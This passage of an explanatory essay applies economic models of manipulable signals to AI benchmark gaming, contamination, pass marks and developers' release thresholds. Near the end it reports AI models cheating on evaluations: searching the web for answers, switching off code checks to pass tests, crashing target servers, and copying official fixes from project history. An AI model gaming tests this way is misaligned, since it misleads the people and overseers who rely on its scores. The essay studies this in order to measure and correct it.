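Here c sets the cost of bias, and x is how much the manager wants a high share price. Only the manager knows x. It can be negative, for instance when the manager is about to receive share options, which are worth more if the price is low on the grant date.

If investors give reported earnings a weight of β, the manager's best choice of bias is b = βx/c. Investors can subtract the average bias but not a manager's deviation from it, so β must satisfy the same kind of equation as before, with the spread of motives in place of the spread of gaming ability. If investors knew the manager's motive x exactly, they could subtract the whole bias, as they do in Stein's earnings model.

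In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, average inflation is also a poor guide to how much information a report has lost. When investors become less certain about managers' motives, they give reports less weight, so managers bias them less on average. The discount shrinks, but the reports become less informative. The same happens in the AI example if average gaming ability stays at 1 while its spread rises from 1 to 2. R² falls from 0.68 to 0.50. Average inflation also falls, from 6.8 points to 5, so a regulator who tracked only average inflation would think the benchmark had improved.

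Managers as a group can gain from being able to bias their reports only if investors don't know their motives. They do gain when the variance of x is larger than the square of its mean. The managers who push the price up are then the ones who most want it high, and investors make only a small correction because they don't know which way a given manager is pushing.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about motives matters in real markets. In 2006, new US rules made companies disclose more about how they paid their executives. The rules didn't change the earnings figures themselves, but they told investors more about why a manager might want to inflate them. Companies came under the rules at different times, and *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports* (Zheng and Zou, 2017) compares those already covered with the others. Share prices responded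 more strongly to earnings reports once a company was covered, mostly among profitable companies. In the model's terms, investors raised β because the disclosures had reduced the spread of possible motives.

The size of the problem in company accounts is less clear. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues estimated it in *How uncertain is the market about managers' reporting objectives?* by fitting a version of Fischer and Verrecchia's model to US data. Share prices and reported earnings gave them only two equations for four unknowns, so they also used cases in which companies had later corrected their accounts, which gave some information about how much managers had misstated.

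The paper concludes that investors' uncertainty about motives is generally small. Average bias is about a quarter of a percent of a company's assets in one version of the model and closer to zero in the other. But the paper also estimates that the loss of information is between half and one standard deviation of the true earnings surprise, which is a lot for an investor trying to learn what that surprise was.

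Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors' uncertainty may be low because companies must disclose so much about their managers' pay and share dealings, and find that this uncertainty is higher in fast-growing firms. AI scores may therefore be less informative than company earnings, since AI developers are growing fast and readers usually know little about how a developer prepared its model for a test. This is only a guess, because nobody has fitted this kind of model to AI benchmarks.

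### Giving a score less weight than it seems to merit

In equilibrium, each reader makes the best possible use of the scores that developers produce. But readers could do better by agreeing in advance to give scores less weight, because developers would then game less. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that, in their model, some reduction in this weight always improves accuracy.

A reader's loss is the average squared gap between the estimate and true quality, measured here as a share of the variance of quality. A reader with no score at all would have a loss of 1. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and the reader subtracts average inflation correctly, the loss is

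loss = (1 − β)² + k²β⁴

The term (1 − β)² arises because the estimate rises by only β when true quality rises by one unit. The other term comes from unpredictable inflation, which has a spread kβ times that of quality. The estimate gives this inflation weight β, so its squared contribution is k²β⁴. Lowering β shrinks this term for two reasons, because developers inflate less and readers count less of the inflation that remains.

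The weight with the smallest loss satisfies

2k²β³ + β = 1

The equilibrium condition, written the same way, is k²β³ + β = 1. At k = 1, the best weight is 0.59, compared with 0.68 in equilibrium, and using it lowers the loss from about 0.32 to 0.29.

At the lower weight, developers game less, so the scores contain more information, and a reader who made full use of them would have a loss of only 0.26. Deliberately giving the scores too little weight adds 0.03. The trade-off is especially favorable for small reductions. Cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.65 reduces the loss from missing information by about 0.02 and adds only 0.004 from using the scores less well. This is because a small departure from the best weight for a given set of scores barely increases the loss, while even a small cut in the weight reduces gaming.

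The reduction should be moderate. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the equilibrium weight, however large k is.

| k | Equilibrium weight | Loss | Best weight with commitment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

These gains in accuracy are small, but developers also waste less on gaming, about a quarter less at k = 1. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can be worth far more when the correlation is strongly negative. In their most extreme case, readers learn almost everything about quality if they can commit and almost nothing if they can't.

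A reader who promises to use the lower weight will have good reason to break that promise. At k = 1, developers who respond to a weight of 0.59 game less than they would in equilibrium, so once the scores are in, the best weight to put on them is 0.74. Keeping to 0.59 would mean ignoring good information. But if developers expect the reader to switch to the higher weight, they will game more from the start, and the weight will return to its equilibrium value of 0.68.

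Frankel and Kartik's example is Google, which is large enough that websites adapt to its search ranking in particular. They argue that Google should give easily manipulated parts of a web page less weight than its data at any given moment would suggest. A regulator might commit to a similarly low weight by writing it into a published rule that is slow to change.

A single buyer among thousands can't do the same, because developers won't game less in response to one buyer. Suppose k = 1 and everyone else uses the equilibrium weight of 0.68. A buyer who switches to 0.59 raises its own loss from 0.32 to 0.33. If all buyers agreed to use 0.59, each would have a loss of 0.29, but any one of them could cut its loss to 0.26 by quietly using 0.74. Like the developers, buyers who each act in their own interest all end up worse off. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about colleges that use admissions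 tests, and suggest that more competition between colleges would make admissions less accurate. They say it would take government policy or collusion to lower the weight in such markets.

### An intermediary that publishes only a combined score

Ball's paper offers a solution for readers who can't commit to limiting how strongly they respond to results. An intermediary sees several results about each sender, combines them into one score by a rule fixed in advance, and passes on only that score. Only the intermediary has to make a commitment, so readers can use the score however they like.

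Suppose developers can game benchmark A, with k = 1, but not benchmark B. A has no noise, while B's noise has the same spread as quality. If readers see both results, they settle on weights of 0.59 for A and 0.21 for B, and their loss is 0.205. An intermediary does best by scoring with weights of 0.52 and 0.29. Developers then have less reason to game A, and the loss falls to 0.193 even though the score relies more on the noisier test. If readers could commit to any weights, they would choose 0.50 and 0.25, for a loss of 0.188. The intermediary achieves about two-thirds of the reduction in loss that full commitment would.

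The rule works because it shows readers only the combined score. A reader who saw both results would notice that A was less inflated than usual and would change the weights to about 0.65 and 0.18, which would bring the gaming back. The reader can't tell from the combined score alone how much of it came from A. Since the extra weight on B keeps the score right on average, the reader's best response is to take it at face value.

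The method needs at least two results because, if the intermediary had only benchmark A and reported its scores at a reduced scale, readers would scale them back up. Ball finds that the rule should underweight a result more when senders differ more in their ability to distort it. The rule should also underweight a result more when the undistorted result is a better indicator of quality, because readers would otherwise rely on it heavily and give senders a strong reason to distort it.

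Ball's example of such an intermediary is FICO, the company behind the main US credit score. It combines details of a person's borrowing into one number for lenders. An organisation that runs several AI benchmarks could publish a combined index in the same way, but it would have to keep the separate results private. This would be hard now, because developers publish their own scores on individual benchmarks, and readers could use those scores to work out the weighting and undo it. Readers would also get less detail from the organisation they rely on to provide it. A customer who wants a model for one purpose, such as writing code, would lose more from this than a lender does, because a lender cares mainly about whether the borrower will repay.

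Some practical evidence suggests that allowing for manipulation in advance improves decisions. Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues (2023), who estimated a similar model in which the decision-maker commits to a rule. The rule they derived from the model did better than one trained without considering manipulation.

### Curved rules and gaming that has some value

All these calculations assume linear rules, in which an extra point on the test always raises the estimate of quality by the same amount. A linear rule gives the best estimate when quality and gaming ability are jointly normal, but otherwise only approximates it. In the example with k = 2, half the developers add 20 points and half add none. A score of 70 could come from an honest developer with a quality of 70 or a gaming developer with a quality of 50, and the second case is about seven times as common. The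 best estimate is therefore 52.4, while the linear rule gives 55. If readers switched to the better estimate, the reward for an extra point would depend on the developer's score, and developers would change how much they gamed.

A designer who can use nonlinear rules can usually do better. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge this in slides on *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020), but defend linear rules as simpler and easier to verify and commit to. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) instead studies rules that can assign any probability of approval to each score. The best rule in this framework may even ask people to submit falsified scores, because the cost of falsifying can help separate those who should be approved from those who shouldn't. The numbers above are therefore a guide to direction and rough size, not the most that a nonlinear rule could achieve.

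The model also assumes that gaming ability has no value to the reader, which isn't always true. A company might hire a developer to adapt an AI model to the company's narrow task. The skill that lets the developer tune an AI model to a benchmark could be part of what the company is paying for.

Frankel and Kartik consider a reader who cares about a mixture of the two traits. Suppose the traits are unrelated, k = 1, and both are measured on scales with the same spread. If gaming ability makes up less than about 38% of the mixture, the reader should still commit to a lower weight than in equilibrium. Above that, the reader should commit to a higher weight, because stronger incentives make scores more informative about gaming ability, which this reader wants to know about.

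The advice can also reverse if the effort is useful in itself, as training on the test task may be. A reader who mainly wants developers to do more such training should reward scores more strongly, even if that loses some accuracy. For contamination, which teaches the model little beyond the answers to one test, a lower weight is still better.

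## What a pass or a top score means when failures can be hidden

Many readers learn only that a model passed, not what it scored. A regulator, a customer or the developer sets a pass mark, and every result above it counts the same. Readers can subtract inflation of a known size from a score on an open-ended scale, but they often can't correct a pass this way, even when they know exactly how much gaming goes on.

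Suppose 60% of models are safe, and an ungamed safety test passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 570 safe and 40 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 570/610 = 93% chance of being safe. The other 390 models fail, and 360 of those are unsafe. Now suppose developers turn half of all failures into passes, for instance by rerunning the test until the model gets through. This adds 15 safe and 180 unsafe models to the passes, and the chance that a passing model is safe drops to 585/805 = 73%. If developers hide every failure this way, all 1,000 models pass and the chance is 60%, the same as before the test.

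| Share of failures hidden | Models that pass, out of 1,000 | Chance that a passing model is safe | Chance that a failing model is safe | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 610 | 93% | 8% | 0.73 |
| Half | 805 | 73% | 8% | 0.28 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | No model fails | 0 |

Even readers who know that developers hide half the failures can be at most 73% confident that a model that passed is safe, because they can't tell how the developer got the pass. An honestly earned pass therefore gives readers no more confidence than any other, although the developer that earned it has good reason to be 93% confident that its model is safe.

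A pass loses most of its credibility while the share of hidden failures is still small. A reader who requires a 90% chance of safety can rely on a pass only if developers hide no more than about one failure in fifteen.

Developers also keep a strong incentive to hide failures as the practice spreads. When nobody else hides failures, hiding one raises readers' belief in a model's safety from 8% to 93%, a gain of 86 points before rounding. When half of all failures are hidden, the gain is 65 points, and when nearly all are, it is still 52. Suspicion weakens the incentive to game a continuous score, but the gain from hiding a failure never falls below 52 points. If that gain outweighs the drawbacks of hiding a failure for every developer, they all do it, and the test carries no information.

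One problem is that developers inflate their scores only enough to pass. If one developer is three points short and another is eight points short, each adds what it needs and both report a pass. If every developer instead added eight points, the examiner could raise the pass mark by eight, and the same developers would pass as if no one had inflated their score.

### Score ceilings

Full marks work like a pass mark at the top of the scale. We can illustrate this with the earlier benchmark, which has a mean quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, by leaving out the noise and capping scores at 60. If developers are honest, 16% of models reach 60, with an average quality of 65. If every developer has eight points of inflation available, 42% reach 60, with an average quality of 59. Readers who know about the eight points can still subtract them from any lower score, so the inflation does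 no harm there. They can't correct a 60 this way, because the inflation behind it could be anything from zero to eight points, so they lose information about the quality of those models.

In September 2026, Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem in it that no AI had yet solved. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch runs and OpenAI paid for. Epoch had written that some of the tier's problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, 83.0% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

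According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and scores normally refer to the other 41. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 out of 41. 量子位 gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2% instead of 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

A model better than Astra can solve at most one more problem. Suppose one model fails 3% of problems like these, another fails 0.5%, and the problems are equally hard and independent. The first would get all 41 right 29% of the time, and the second 81% of the time. A reader who sees a perfect score, and considered both models equally likely beforehand, should still think there is about a one in four chance that it came from the weaker one.

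### Saturation through ability and saturation through gaming

Many models can score near the maximum on a benchmark because they have become good at the task or because their developers have gamed the benchmark. If the ability is real, a buyer can still infer from a top score that the model can do this kind of work, but not which of the top models is best. If the scores come from gaming, the buyer can't even infer that the model can do the work.

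The evidence on Tier 4 points mostly to real ability. OpenAI had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the earlier version, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. If that access had inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The held-out problems may have been easier, which could hide some inflation on the others.

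Astra's score is better evidence because it is so high. Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems in June 2026 while correcting errors, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should remain if the division stayed the same. A model that missed only one of the 41 problems must have solved at least 12 held-out problems, which OpenAI's access to the other problems can't explain. This argument has a small gap because OpenAI's servers had received the held-out questions, though not the solutions, when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website.

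The method behind an answer also matters, because the test checks only the final result. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

A harder test can separate models again. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026, so no model trained before then could have memorized a solution. Astra solved two within the fixed budget of $300 per problem, for an official score of 3%. It solved five with bigger budgets and repeated attempts, which Epoch AI did not count in that score. The four other models tested all scored zero. They had scored differently on Tier 4 or been released at different times, but a test that is too hard hides such differences, as does one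 that is too easy.

ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, is a more doubtful case. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen these older flaws in training, so it built a version from 20 flaws published between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39%. The 61-point gap doesn't measure how much exposure inflated the first score, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. But the perfect score alone couldn't show how much of it came from exposure. Astra still beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions, so the saturated test correctly ranked the two models.

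### A pass mark designed for people who cheat

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test for a yes-or-no decision when candidates can secretly falsify the test's inputs. Its main example is car emissions, where manufacturers installed software that cut emissions only during tests. In the model, the examiner commits to a test, and the candidate then decides how much to falsify. Larger falsifications cost the candidate more. The examiner knows these costs but can't see the falsification.

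Put on a scale of points, one of their examples has models spread evenly between 30 and 80, and the reader wants to approve those at 60 or above. These are the compliant ones. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and raising a result by d points costs

2d / (10 + d)

If the pass mark is 60, a developer will falsify a model's score by up to ten points to reach it, so every model with a true score of 50 or more passes. A third of the approved models are then non-compliant.

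Setting the pass mark at 70 solves this. A model at 60 needs ten falsified points to pass, which cost its developer exactly 1, so falsifying is just worthwhile. A model at 59 needs eleven, which cost 1.05, so its developer doesn't falsify. Every compliant model passes and every non-compliant one fails, just as they would if the reader could see true quality.

This works only because the developers of compliant models between 60 and 70 cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best test has to induce it. The developers who bear the cost deserved approval anyway. One with a model at 64 has to spend three-quarters of the value of approval on falsifying. Averaged over all compliant models, including those at 70 or above that needn't falsify, the cost is 31% of the value of approval. If the developer with the 64 refuses to falsify, its model fails even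 though it meets the real requirement. (In the paper's main version of the test, the model instead gets a 25% chance of approval, which is worth as much to the developer as falsifying.) If the developer could make its model six points safer for a similar cost, the higher pass mark would do some good, but the paper's analysis doesn't include that option.

A higher pass mark isn't enough when the cost of falsifying is lower. Suppose the cost falls to 1.3d/(10 + d). Even with the mark at 80, the top of the scale, the developer of a model at 59 could falsify its way to a certain pass at a cost of 0.88 and come out 0.12 ahead. The best test therefore gives that model a 12% chance of approval if its developer reports honestly, so that the developer gains nothing by falsifying. Models further from the standard get smaller chances. Without these chances, the developer of every model above about 47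 would falsify to get certain approval, so the reader accepts a few bad approvals to avoid many more.

When results are even easier to falsify, the test also has to reject some good models. If a top result guaranteed approval, the examiner would have to give extremely bad models some chance of approval to deter falsification. The examiner does better by approving top results only some of the time.

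| Cost of falsifying by d points | Standard | Compliant models approved | A model at 50 approved | Average falsification cost for compliant models, as a share of approval's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d/(10 + d) | 70 | 100% | 0% | 31% |
| 1.3d/(10 + d) | 80 | 100% | 2.5% | 59% |
| d/(10 + d) | 80 | 80% | 5% | 45% |
| Nothing | None works | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row the test reveals nothing, and the reader rejects every model because the average one, at 55, falls short.

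Detecting falsification helps most when falsifying is easy. If readers can see how much a developer falsifies and can commit to rejecting any developer that falsifies, they get every decision right. If they can see it but can't make that commitment, they can still do well with a test that has a third possible result between pass and fail.

Suppose 40% of a developer's models are good, the developer can disguise bad models as good ones without effort or penalty, and approving a bad model does as much harm as approving a good one does good. Good models get a clear pass two-thirds of the time and a borderline result otherwise. Bad models get a borderline result two-ninths of the time and otherwise fail. Half of the borderline models are good, which is just enough for the reader to approve them. If the developer disguises any bad models, more of the borderline results come from bad models, and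 a reader who can see the falsification stops approving borderline models. At best, the developer gains as many approvals from extra clear passes as it loses from borderline results, so it has no reason to falsify. The reader gets two-thirds of the benefit of perfect information, compared with none if the falsification were hidden.

Perez-Richet and Skreta suggest that a testing agency could either publish the amount of falsification it detected alongside each result or lower the result accordingly. Their analysis assumes perfect detection. They expect the idea to still work when detection is imperfect, but they don't model that case.

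### Approval that depends on a stated probability

Sometimes evaluators judge a reporter's own estimate, such as an AI model's stated confidence that an action will succeed. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a reporter with two rewards. The first comes from a scoring rule that rewards accuracy once the outcome is known, and would by itself make honest reporting the best strategy. The second is approval, which depends on the same reported estimate.

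If each extra point of stated confidence raised the chance of approval by the same amount, reporters would exaggerate. Under the scoring rule in the example below, they would all exaggerate equally, except near the ends of the scale, and readers could subtract the exaggeration, as with signal jamming. But a linear approval rule like this can't approve everyone above a threshold and reject everyone below it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the approver's best rule is never linear, provided that approval isn't too valuable compared with accuracy. Under the best rule, some reporters therefore exaggerate by different amounts.

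The exaggeration need not harm the approver. Suppose the approver wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success. A reporter who believes p but states r loses (r − p)² in accuracy, and approval is worth 0.09 in the same units. The approver should set the bar at 0.7, which the paper calls the *reserve*. A reporter who believes 0.4 would lose 0.3² = 0.09 by stating 0.7, and so is indifferent. One who believes 0.5 would lose only 0.04, and so exaggerates. One who believes 0.39 would lose slightly more than approval is worth. The bar of 0.7 therefore perfectly separates reporters who believe at least 0.4 from those who believe less, however their beliefs are distributed.

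The approver can sort perfectly even if approval becomes more likely gradually. In this example, the chance of approval can rise in a straight line from zero at 0.55 to certainty at 0.7. If it has to rise more slowly, sorting is no longer perfect, though the loss is tiny when the slope is only slightly too low.

The figure is less useful to other readers, such as investors and insurers. Everyone whose belief is between 0.4 and 0.7 states 0.7, so if beliefs are evenly spread, their average belief is 0.55. Readers who take 0.7 at face value will be too optimistic, and no correction can recover the individual beliefs.

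If approval is worth more than 0.36, which is what a proposer loses by stating 1 instead of 0.4, no bar works. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the approver can still sort proposals at the right point by approving only those who state 1, and only some of the time. When approval is worth 0.72, the approver has to reject half of the good proposals. Perez-Richet and Skreta's test has to reject some good candidates for much the same reason.

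### How far this fits a developer's release thresholds

Large AI developers publish thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses one is supposed to get stronger safeguards or stay unreleased. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

Both papers support setting such a threshold well below the worrying level, with a margin as large as the understatement a developer would find worthwhile. But both assume that one party commits to an approval rule and a separate party wants approval. A developer often writes its own release threshold, runs the test and makes the decision. It can revise the threshold when a result is inconvenient, so a stricter threshold constrains it less than one set by a regulator would.

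OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards after the model crossed the threshold. A developer has less reason to hide a result that leads to more safeguards than one that leads to a ban. OpenAI also presents Astra's cybersecurity skill as a selling point, so reporting the result is some evidence of candour, but weaker evidence than it appears.

Of Perez-Richet and Skreta's assumptions, the worst fit for release thresholds is that honesty is free and falsification costs money. A developer can keep a danger score low by testing less thoroughly, which saves money. This puts release thresholds near the bottom row of the table above, where a test with hidden falsification is useless and only detection helps. Random approval would also be hard to defend. Perez-Richet and Skreta's reader can balance a few bad approvals against many good ones, but a regulator may not accept even a small chance of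 approving a model that could help someone build a weapon.

A margin also has to suit a particular cost of cheating, and that cost varies between developers. The pass mark of 70 that sorted models perfectly no longer does so if one developer can falsify scores at half the cost. That developer can raise a model from 30, the worst on the market, to 70 for 0.8 and get it approved, while an honest developer with a model at 69 is rejected.

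Scored reporting also requires someone to observe the outcome. If a developer states a 99% chance that its safeguards will hold, a reader can reward accuracy only by seeing whether they hold, and serious failures are too rare for that. Lovén and Tarkoma estimate that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so catching one of 0.01 takes something like 10,000 outcomes, while one of 0.3 takes about ten. When the developer has almost nothing at stake in accuracy and a great deal at stake in approval, no workable threshold for approval exists. The result fits better where an AI agent asks permission for thousands of small actions and its overseer soon learns how each one turned out.

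## Measuring how inflated benchmark scores are

Readers can't tell from benchmark scores alone how inflated the scores are on average or how much the inflation varies across developers, so they need estimates of both. Researchers estimate inflation by comparing a score with one that gaming shouldn't have affected, or by looking for signs of gaming in what a model has memorized and in records of its work.

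### Fresh copies of an old test

The most direct method is to write a new test that matches the old one and see how far scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. People wrote all 1,205 problems in the new version, GSM1k, without help from AI, and the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original.

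A drop is evidence of inflation only if the two tests are equally hard, so the researchers compared their difficulty. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both.

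Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, whatever its size, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. The models with large drops could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models may have done well because their developers kept GSM8k out of the training data, or because they could solve such problems anyway and seeing them in training made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed GSM8k from the training data for that model alone. If they are right, a model that shows no drop on school arithmetic may still have inflated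 scores on harder tests, where memorized answers help more.

A drop of two or three points for a single model may be chance. If a model's true success rate is 80% on two 1,200-question tests, the difference between its scores has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. GSM1k seems slightly easier than the original, so the drops may understate inflation a little.

Fresh copies can't reveal training on the test task. If a developer drills a model on thousands of similar arithmetic problems, its score rises on both tests and there is no drop between them. A drop also doesn't show what caused the inflation. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but was not especially likely to generate the GSM8k questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a second model, which graded Math-Shepherd's reasoning during training, passed on information about the solutions. The Llemma models had seen a few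 GSM8k problems but showed almost no drop.

A new test also becomes less reliable with use, because its questions can end up in training data. To test closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the developers' servers and trust the developers not to train on them.

### Questions from before and after the training cut-off

A model can't have memorized the answer to a question that arose after its training data ended. Researchers can therefore compare its results on questions from before and after that date, without writing a matching test. But the newer questions may also be harder, as may the newer software flaws in ExploitBench.

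*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) collects 1,646 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, with outcomes between July 2024 and July 2026. It uses a market forecast made before each outcome to measure the question's difficulty. If a model beats the market by a wide margin on questions resolved before its training cut-off but not on later ones, its training data probably included the earlier answers. The study also repeats the comparison with false cut-off dates, where no such change should appear.

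Another of its analyses uses Hubble, a set of language models trained in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on benchmark documents a known number of times, and the other had the same training without them. Measured accuracy rose with every increase in repetitions. Because the two models differ in nothing else, this is much cleaner evidence that contamination inflates scores than any comparison between companies' models. But outsiders don't know how many times a test appeared in a commercial model's training data, so they can't use the result to correct that model's score.

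Comparing dates also misses inflation that raises scores equally on old and new questions, such as training on the test task. A model with web access can also look up answers published after its training ended. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that surveys of the subject overlook such cases when they define contamination as overlap between training and test data.

### Giving every model the same preparation

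In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the idea of training on the test task and a way to adjust for it, which is to train all the models enough on the task and then compare them again. They don't regard training on the test task as malpractice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this adjustment to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. Newer models had seemed to score higher than older ones with the same amount of computing power, but after the adjustment both followed the same trend. The newer models' apparent advantage came from preparation for the test, so a reader comparing models of different ages should not assume that both scores are equally inflated. After the adjustment, much smaller models could also do better than guessing, which only large models had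 seemed able to do before.

The method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* prepares models without a separate set of training examples. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, but the rankings agreed much better after equal preparation. On GSM8K and a variant called GSM-plus-mini, the rankings already agreed, and preparation left them unchanged. This is a useful check because a procedure that merely shuffled the models would have disrupted this agreement.

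Outsiders can only do this with models they are able to train, which excludes most leading commercial ones unless the developer helps. Practice also doesn't erase memorized answers, so a contaminated model keeps its advantage. And a customer uses a model as sold. If one model needs extra training to match another, the customer may reasonably prefer the one that doesn't, even if the two tie after equal preparation. (A test owner could also prepare all models equally so that developers have less to gain from doing it themselves, which is a question of test design.)

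### Probing a model's memory

A developer can search its own training data for the text of a test, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that such searches miss paraphrased questions and training sets derived from a benchmark. Outsiders, who usually can't see the data, can instead try to get the model to reproduce test material it has memorized. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 filled in hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time, well above chance.

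OpenAI used a more persistent probe on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix 500 real bugs in public software projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the task and its official solution, and over 15 turns it tried different ways of drawing details out of the other model. A separate model judged how much each reply revealed and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

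For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced its description and solution, including the line numbers. The probe therefore shows contamination at all three developers, but OpenAI gives no rate for each model, so the developers can't be compared.

The benchmark's faulty grading increased the advantage models gained from contamination. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 hard tasks it covered. In some, the tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so a model that remembered the original fix could pass where a good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved them all from memory, memorization added about six points to its score.

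The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that once a test is partly contaminated, most of the remaining information comes from the few hard questions that models haven't seen. On SWE-bench Verified, a large share of the hard questions were faulty, so looking only at the hard questions would not have helped much.

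In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass some broken ones to reach 80%. It could pass them through memory, good guesses or tests that accept incomplete fixes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

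A memory probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that a score is clean. Suppose a developer trained on 20 of a test's 200 questions, and the model has a 5% chance of reciting each question it has seen. A probe that tries all 200 would find nothing 36% of the time. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) therefore argues that an auditor who reports no contamination should also report how much the audit could have detected. It adds that inflation depends on how the model saw the questions and how many of them it would otherwise have got wrong, as well as on the share it saw.

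Probes can also overestimate inflation. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs of memorization in a model's internal activity, and estimates inflation by comparing the model's accuracy on the questions that look most and least memorized. Easy questions tend to be short and formulaic and to recur online, so they may look memorized when they are just easy. To correct for this, the paper compares questions of equal difficulty, as judged by models that are older than the test or whose training data has been verified not to contain it. Even then, selecting the questions and measuring accuracy on the same data produces apparent inflation in a model that has never seen the test, so accuracy has to be measured on questions set aside beforehand.

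### Reading what models did during the test

When a model works through a task with tools, the evaluator can keep a transcript of every command and reply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results for CAISI in November 2025, count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it.

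| Test | How models cheated | Share of transcripts in which cheating produced a pass (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacking known software flaws | Crashed the target server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

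These rates are minimums, because the tool may have missed some cases. They also don't translate directly into inflation, because a model that cheated to pass a task might otherwise have solved it honestly. Hamin and Edelman give one rate for each kind of cheating without breaking it down by model, so readers can't tell how much cheating varied between models.

Other cases suggest that inflation can vary widely. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history, where the official fixes were stored. If it could not have solved any of those tasks without copying, its score should have been about 61%. Subtracting the fraction of a point that CAISI found on a version of the same benchmark would have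 left its score far too high.

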